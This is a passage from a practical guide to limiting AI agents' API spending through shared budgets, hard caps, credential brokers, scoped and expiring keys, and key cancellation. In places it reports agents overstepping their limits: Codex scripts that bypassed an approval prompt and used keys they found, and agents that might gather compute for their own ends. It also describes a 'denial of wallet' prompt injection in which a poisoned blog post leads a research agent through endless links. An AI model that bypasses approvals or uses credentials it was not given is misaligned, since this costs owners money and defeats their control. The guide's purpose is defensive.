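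Rate limits make the formula more useful because they hold down *r*. Suppose an owner limits a project to 30 requests a minute, and each costs about 24 cents, as in the Codex burst. The project can spend about $432 an hour, or $72 during a ten-minute delay. An owner who can't afford more than $600 would need to set the cap at about $528.

### One budget for a family of agents

A project cap covers everything that uses the project's keys, but it can't limit one task to $100 and another to $20. To do that, the owner needs a separate budget for each task, shared by the task's subagents. If each subagent had its own budget, the total the task could spend would grow with the number of agents.

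The fix is for a parent to fund each child from its own allowance. Starting a child moves money from one agent to another without adding any, and a child that finishes early returns what it didn't spend. At every moment,

money still available to all agents + money spent = original budget

Here is how it works for a main agent with $100:

| Event | Main agent has | Subagents have | Spent | Total |
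|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Main agent starts four subagents with $20 each | $20 | $80 | $0 | $100 |
| One subagent starts three of its own with $5 each | $20 | $80 | $0 | $100 |
| Another finishes, having spent $12, and returns $8 | $28 | $60 | $12 | $100 |
| Main agent starts a fifth subagent with $20 | $8 | $80 | $12 | $100 |
| Main agent asks for a sixth with $20 | Refused | $80 | $12 | $100 |

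By the fifth row, the family has included nine agents. With separate $20 budgets, they could have spent $180, and nothing would have stopped the sixth subagent from raising the total to $200.

A program outside the agents has to keep this ledger and refuse calls that would exceed the remaining balance. It also has to set money aside before each call. Otherwise, 20 subagents sharing a last $5 could all check the balance at once, see enough for a $4 request and spend $80 between them. The program knows the input's length and the reply's maximum length, so it can reserve the highest possible price and refund what the call doesn't use. For a Claude Fable 5.2 request with 20,000 tokens of uncached input and at most 16,000 of output, it would reserve 80 cents. If the model wrote only 500 tokens, it would refund 62 cents.

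Reserving money for each subagent leaves some of it idle. A subagent with $15 it doesn't need can keep another that has run out from continuing. Smaller initial grants help if subagents can request more.

Some services already apply one limit across several keys or workspaces. LLM Gateway's *Per-Member Budgets, Developer Role & PDF Invoices* describes a single budget for all of a person's keys, so creating another key doesn't increase it. The service checks this budget before it passes a request to the provider. Anthropic's organisation limit applies even when the workspace limits add up to more.

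The ledger covers only calls that go through it, so if an agent finds another key and calls the provider directly, the family can spend money outside the ledger. The owner therefore still needs a provider-side cap on every key the agent can reach. The agent also shouldn't be able to reach an OpenAI admin key, because OpenAI's *Spend Limit* reference shows that one request with such a key can delete the organisation's hard limit.

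### Alerts from the bill

Billing data includes every call the provider charges for, even calls made by an agent's scripts that the agent's own log doesn't record, so the Codex owner now recommends basing alerts on billing or usage data.

Alerts work best when each key has one purpose, unlike the Gemini key that the scripts and the application shared. Since 4 August, OpenAI has let customers group usage and costs by key, on its dashboards and through an API. An owner could therefore write a program that checks spending on the application's key every few minutes while agents are working and disables the key if spending jumps. This would let the owner use reporting to stop spending, after a delay that depends on how up to date the figures are.

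Google and Amazon also look for unusual spending automatically. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes a system that learns a project's normal daily costs, flags unusual changes before the final figures arrive and lists the three billing items most responsible. In August, AWS extended its detector to other companies' models on Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Owners don't have to choose a threshold for either system, which helps those who don't know what their agents normally cost.

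But an alert's delay includes the time a person takes to respond. If an alert about an agent spending $1,200 an hour arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can spend another $75,600. Alerts help customers decide which limits to set, and they are useful for accounts like METR's where the customer couldn't set one, but they are a poor substitute for a cap on an agent that works overnight.

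### Unbounded consumption

Security specialists treat a missing spending limit as a flaw in itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* describes the category as a lack of hard limits on the computing power, tokens or outside services that a single request can use.

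Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, calls it "denial of wallet" when an application keeps working normally while its bill grows. In one of her examples, an attacker takes over a blog post that a research agent is likely to read and fills it with links to hundreds of fake articles, each of which leads to more. The agent follows the links because its job is to research the topic.

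The category is useful because it doesn't depend on motive, so an owner can add a limit without knowing whether the next large bill will come from a thief, a bug or an agent that does more than it was asked to. A monthly cap isn't enough by itself, because one bad task could use up the whole month's budget.

### What a hard cap can break

A hard spending limit blocks useful calls as well as wasteful ones, and OpenAI warns that it can interrupt production traffic. If an agent and a shop's support chatbot share a project, the agent can take the chatbot offline by using up the budget. A thief with a stolen key could do the same on purpose. Separate projects prevent this, as long as the agent can't reach the chatbot's key and the organisation's own limit is high enough to cover both projects.

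Some spending limits can cause permanent losses. When a project reaches its AWS spend limit, AWS stops all of the project's resources, and if the owner does nothing for 90 days, it permanently deletes the data. AWS also offers an optional control that shuts down whatever costs most about four days before the project would reach its limit. If that is a customised model running on reserved Bedrock capacity, AWS deletes the model's weights and the owner has to train it again. This seems too destructive for anyone who only wanted to stop an agent from overspending. Google Cloud's cap pauses one service in one project and deletes nothing.

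Restoring service can also remove the protection. If someone lifts Google Cloud's cap during the month without also raising the amount, it won't trigger again until the next month. Someone who lifts it in a hurry to get a chatbot working could leave a runaway agent with no project cap until then.

An agent that hits a $100 cap when its task needed $105 may cost the owner $100 and produce nothing usable. Owners can reduce this loss by telling agents to save their progress regularly and having the harness warn them when they have used most of their budget. The warning has to come early enough to leave money for a final summary.

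### Approving each purchase or setting an allowance

Requiring an agent to ask its owner before every purchase quickly becomes impractical for model calls. The Codex scripts made 1,917 requests at about 24 cents each. At five seconds per approval, the owner would have needed more than two and a half hours to approve them all, and would probably have stopped reading them long before the end.

In the forum discussion of that case, one user proposed that Codex ask before switching from a subscription to metered calls, and that the approval cover a fixed amount for the task. The owner agreed, because people would start approving a simple yes-or-no prompt out of habit. With a $50 allowance, the scripts would have made about 210 requests before stopping. The owner could then have looked at the results and decided whether to spend another $400 on the remaining files.

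An allowance is the better choice for many small purchases if the owner can estimate a reasonable amount. Agents are bad at predicting their own costs, so the estimate should be based on similar past tasks, with some margin. People then only need to step in for unusual cases. Jamf, for example, lets administrators grant an engineer a higher limit that expires automatically. Anthropic says members of organisations on its Enterprise plan can request an increase, which an administrator reviews.

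Individual approval still makes sense for purchases that are rare, large or hard to reverse, such as renting a group of servers. It also makes sense for an agent's first charge to a new account, even if that charge is only a few cents. After that, an allowance can replace individual approval for routine charges to the account.

Neither method works if it exists only in the agent's own program. The Codex scripts bypassed the prompt at the subscription limit, and they would have bypassed a better prompt too. The owner needed a budget on the key itself, or a key the scripts couldn't read.

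## How can an agent have model access without holding the key?

The owner can keep the key in a credential broker outside the agent's sandbox. The broker adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the provider, so the agent gets replies without ever having a key it could copy or leak. The agent can still spend the owner's money through the broker, so the owner also has to limit what the key can do and which requests the broker will forward.

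### Narrowing the key first

Anyone who misuses a broker gets whatever access its key allows, so it makes sense to start by scoping the key, which means restricting what it can do, for how long and from where. OpenAI and Anthropic both support much of this. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, *Admin APIs* and *IP allowlist*, and on Anthropic's *Workspaces* and its authentication guide.

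| Restriction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Service account that works in one project | Service account with a key for one workspace or several |
| Models | List of allowed or blocked models for each project | Rate limits for each model in a workspace |
| Network addresses | Up to 50 addresses or ranges, for a project or the whole organisation | Address allowlist |
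| Lifetime | Short-lived tokens | Expiry date on each key, or short-lived tokens |

An owner who gives each agent and service its own key can trace a strange charge more easily and cancel one key without affecting the others. Giving each its own project is better still, because a project can have its own spending limit. OpenAI allows 2,000 projects by default and Anthropic 100 workspaces, which is enough for a small team but not for a company with thousands of agents.

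A new OpenAI key has full permissions unless the owner restricts them, and a service account's key can read and change everything in its project. An IP address allowlist mainly protects against stolen keys, and it suits servers better than laptops, whose addresses change.

Coding agents shouldn't have administrative keys. An OpenAI admin key can't call a model, but an agent could use it to create a key that can. A request to create a service account also returns a new API key, according to AprovanLabs, whose site reproduces part of OpenAI's API reference.

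Anthropic's *API Keys* reference lists ways to view and update keys but not to create them. A personal key is still dangerous because it carries all its owner's permissions. If an administrator creates one without restricting it to a single workspace, anyone who pastes it into an agent's settings lets the agent make administrative requests as well as model calls.

### Credentials that expire

A short expiry limits how long a stolen key can be used. Anthropic lets the owner set an expiry when creating a key, with presets from 3 hours to 30 days.

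Both companies also offer workload identity federation, which removes the need for a stored key. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the platform that runs the agent, such as Google Cloud or Kubernetes, issues a signed token that identifies the agent. The agent's software sends this token to Anthropic, which checks it against rules the owner has set and returns an access token. The access token lasts an hour by default, but the owner can set any lifetime from a minute to 24 hours. The software repeats the exchange shortly before the access token expires.

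This does little to restrain the agent, because an agent that can read the signed token can generally make the same exchange. It does make theft harder, because a thief like METR's, who used one key for three weeks, would have to get back into the server whenever a token expired. As another safeguard, the tokens OpenAI issues for its API can't carry administrative permissions, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

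A leftover API key can defeat this setup. Anthropic's software gives `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` priority over federation, so it keeps using a forgotten key without warning. Codex uses federation ahead of API keys and saved logins, although its federation support is still in beta.

### What the broker does with a request

A broker that also controls spending would handle each request in five steps:

1. The agent sends the request to an address on its own machine, with a placeholder instead of a key.
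2. The broker works out which agent or sandbox sent it.
3. The broker checks whether that agent may use this model, and whether enough of its allowance remains.
4. It sets aside the most the request could cost, swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request.
5. When the reply arrives, it deducts the actual cost and passes the reply to the agent.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw and other agents in a sandbox, does most of this, but not the accounting. Its broker is part of a companion program, OpenShell. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes the older and simpler of OpenShell's two routes. The owner registers a provider key with OpenShell and picks a model. Software in the sandbox then sends requests to `https://inference.local` with a dummy key such as "unused".

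OpenShell intercepts each request and refuses it unless it is one of a few approved types. It removes any credential and most of the headers from an approved request, changes the model name to the one the owner picked, adds the real key and forwards the modified request.

Changing the model name in requests stops an agent that the owner has put on Claude Haiku 5.5 from switching to the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 by asking for it. The approved request types also exclude batch jobs. But the filters NVIDIA describes cover the request type, headers and model, so an agent might still be able to ask for OpenAI's background mode, or for tools on the provider's servers, in the body of an ordinary request.

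The main drawback of this route is that all the sandboxes on one OpenShell gateway share a provider and a model. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* describes a newer NemoClaw route that gives each sandbox its own connection. The agent calls the provider's usual address with a placeholder key. OpenShell checks the destination, the type of request and the program making it, then supplies the real key. If the owner has approved only the agent's own program, the program check could stop a stray Python script from calling the model, but it probably wouldn't stop the agent from starting a second copy of that program.

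Owners should check which version they have, because the protection has changed. An April preview of the documentation listed NVIDIA's own provider key among the credentials that NVIDIA passed into the sandbox as environment variables, where an agent could read it. By June, NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to give an AI coding agent access* (2026) described a design that kept the key outside the sandbox and left the provider's public address out of the default network rules.

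### What the agent can still spend

An agent that can't read the key can still make many calls with it. NVIDIA's routing documentation doesn't describe any limit on spending or tokens, so NemoClaw's owners need another way to impose one.

The broker is a good place for it because, unlike the harness, it can cover subagents, second copies and scripts alike. Besides the total, the broker should limit how many requests run at once, since this determines how fast the money goes:

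hourly spending = requests at once × cost per request × (3,600 ÷ seconds per request)

A script that keeps 20 requests running, each taking ten seconds and costing 18 cents (the price of a modest request to Claude Fable 5.2), spends about $1,300 an hour. Allowing only five requests at once cuts that to $324. Allowing all 20 but only to Claude Haiku 5.5 cuts it to $16, so for simple work, restricting the model can save more than restricting the number of simultaneous requests.

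OpenShell can forward requests to any service that uses OpenAI's request format, including one on the owner's machine. An owner could therefore have OpenShell send the sandbox's requests to a second program that tracks spending and forwards them to the provider. The second program would hold the provider key, and OpenShell would hold only a credential for that program.

Accounting software also has bugs. LiteLLM (2026), which makes a program for sending requests to many providers, reports that an error in its price list in January left some users without cost tracking for newer models for about 20 minutes. The calls still went through, so a dollar limit based on those figures might not have counted them. In July, another fault broke caching for Claude Code on Amazon's Bedrock service. Requests still succeeded, but some teams spent two or three times as much per day for the same work. A hard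 cap at the provider is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the broker's figures.

### Keys the broker doesn't manage

Like a shared budget, a broker controls only the requests that go through it. The scripts in the $453 Codex case could have used either of the keys they found to bypass a broker.

According to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, one of the coding agents NemoClaw supports won't start if its environment or certain login files contain values that look like credentials. These checks might not find a key in an ordinary project file, so owners need to remove files that contain keys or hide them from the sandbox. They also need to block direct connections to any provider the agent doesn't need.

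The newer NemoClaw route makes blocking harder because the agent has to reach the provider's usual address. A stray key would work there if OpenShell only fills in its own placeholder rather than replacing every credential. An owner can test this by sending a request from the sandbox with a different, nearly worthless key and checking which account is billed.

### The broker as a target

A service that holds many customers' keys is an attractive target for hackers. Braintrust, which companies use to test and monitor their AI applications, stores customers' provider keys so that it can call models for them. On 4 May 2026, it discovered that hackers had broken into one of its Amazon accounts and probably gained access to those keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company locked the account, replaced its own internal secrets and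 emailed customers the next day. It advised all of them to replace any organisation-level provider keys they had used with Braintrust.

Braintrust confirmed that the breach affected one customer. It was still investigating suspicious spikes in AI model use reported by three others. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that tools like this become a "credential warehouse", and that one break-in can spread to dozens of provider accounts.

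Paganini (2026) adds in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that Braintrust planned to show customers when each key had changed and who had changed it. This would help a customer with dozens of keys check that no old ones remained.

Unlike Braintrust, OpenShell is a local broker, and an attacker would gain much less from breaching a broker on the owner's machine that holds one capped key. But local brokers can be vulnerable through their updates. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a version containing malware that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a similar attack in March, in which malicious packages searched for environment variables and cloud credentials. That month, LiteLLM also found that one of its features could write keys into its logs, where administrators could read them. Anyone who runs a broker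 should be slow to install new versions and careful about what it logs.

I think a broker is still worth having.

 Without one, the owner has to protect a key in every sandbox instead of a key in one program.

### Cancelling a key

To replace a key in an orderly way, the owner creates a new one, installs it wherever the old one was used, confirms that requests succeed, and then deletes the old one. If a thief is already using the old key, the owner has to cancel it first and then repair whatever breaks.

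Finding every copy of the key is usually the slow part. Anthropic tells customers moving to federation to check container settings, secrets in automated build systems, and shell startup files. For an agent, the list should also include `.env` files, login files, outside services such as Braintrust, and saved transcripts, which may still contain a key the agent printed. Anthropic lets customers disable a key and re-enable it later, so an owner who isn't sure what depends on a key can disable it briefly and see what fails.

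With a broker, there may be only one copy of the key to replace. OpenShell passes a new key to running sandboxes within about five seconds, without restarting them. This helps after a theft, but it doesn't stop a runaway agent, because the agent's sandbox gets the new key too. To stop the agent, the owner has to cut its allowance to zero or disconnect its sandbox from the broker.

Cancelling the key makes a subagent's next model call fail, but the subagent can still finish a command it has already started, or look for another key. It is safer to cut off the broker first, then stop the main agent, its subagents and any background sessions. The owner should also cancel batch jobs and hosted sessions at the provider, because they may keep running after the key is cancelled. The owner can replace the key last, unless someone has stolen it.

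All this is much harder when production and experiments share a key. Suppose an owner sees strange charges that could reach $5,000 by morning, and cancelling the key would take a shop's chatbot offline at a cost of $2,000. If *p* is the chance that the charges are unauthorised, cancelling is worthwhile when

*p* × $5,000 > $2,000

so the owner should be at least 40% sure. If the key serves only an experiment, and stopping it wastes $20 of work, a chance of 0.4% is enough. Separate keys let owners act on a suspicion.

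### How well do these measures work?

The documentation from NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic explains how these controls work, but doesn't measure how much unwanted spending they prevent. It is also hard to tell how many owners use them. Kanoon's *Aembit Adds Workload Identity Federation Support for the Claude API* advertises a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals on how they secure AI agents. A survey like that can show what organisations say they do, but not whether those practices work.

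A better test would give agents the same long tasks with and without a broker, leave a spare key in a nearby folder, and compare what they spent on each account. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the main argument for brokers is that a program that never receives a key can't leak it. How often this prevents a loss is unknown.

### A setup for a coding agent with subagents

Suppose a developer wants an agent to improve a customer-service chatbot, with up to four subagents, using GPT-6.2 Sol. A 200-request session on that model costs about $4, so five sessions should cost about $20. The developer expects to run 15 such tasks a month and could set things up like this:

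- **Provider account.** The agent's work has its own OpenAI project, with a $400 hard monthly cap, GPT-6.2 Sol as the only allowed model and an allowlist containing only the broker's address. The live chatbot uses a different project, and its key isn't on this machine.
- **Broker.** It holds a restricted key for the agent's project. Each task gets a $40 allowance, which all its agents share, and at most five requests can run at once. The broker refuses batch jobs, background requests and provider-hosted tools.
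- **Sandbox.** It contains no other provider keys and has no direct route to any provider. It shuts down after eight hours, along with everything inside it.
- **Harness and instructions.** The harness allows one layer of four subagents. The brief tells the agent to use only this allowance, and to save its work and ask if it needs more.
- **Chatbot tests.** The test version of the chatbot calls the broker with its own $5 allowance, enough for over a hundred requests with 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The agent can test it without the live key.

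The table shows which measures stop or limit unwanted spending in each of the four situations.

| Measure | Accident | Theft or manipulation | Unauthorised spending on the task | Resource gathering for the agent's own ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 cap on a separate project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $40 allowance, five requests at once | Yes | Manipulation only | Yes | Yes |
| Real key outside the sandbox | No | Theft only | Partly | Partly |
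| Address allowlist | No | Theft only | No | Partly |
| No other keys or direct routes | Yes | Theft only | Yes | Yes |
| One layer of four subagents | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Shutdown after eight hours | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Written spending rule | No | No | Partly | No |

Removing other keys helps prevent accidents, because a forgotten environment variable can switch an agent to the wrong account. An agent determined to get more computing power could use a script to bypass the limit on subagents, but the script would still draw on the $40.

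If an agent stuck in a loop kept five requests of that size running at once, and each took ten seconds, it would use up the allowance in about half an hour and stop long before the eight-hour shutdown. The monthly cap matters if the broker fails or the developer keeps approving new allowances.

The developer should test the setup before letting an agent use it unattended. From inside the sandbox, they can search for keys, try to call OpenAI directly and send six requests at once. They should also start a task with subagents, stop the main agent and watch the broker's log for a few minutes. If requests keep arriving, something is still running.
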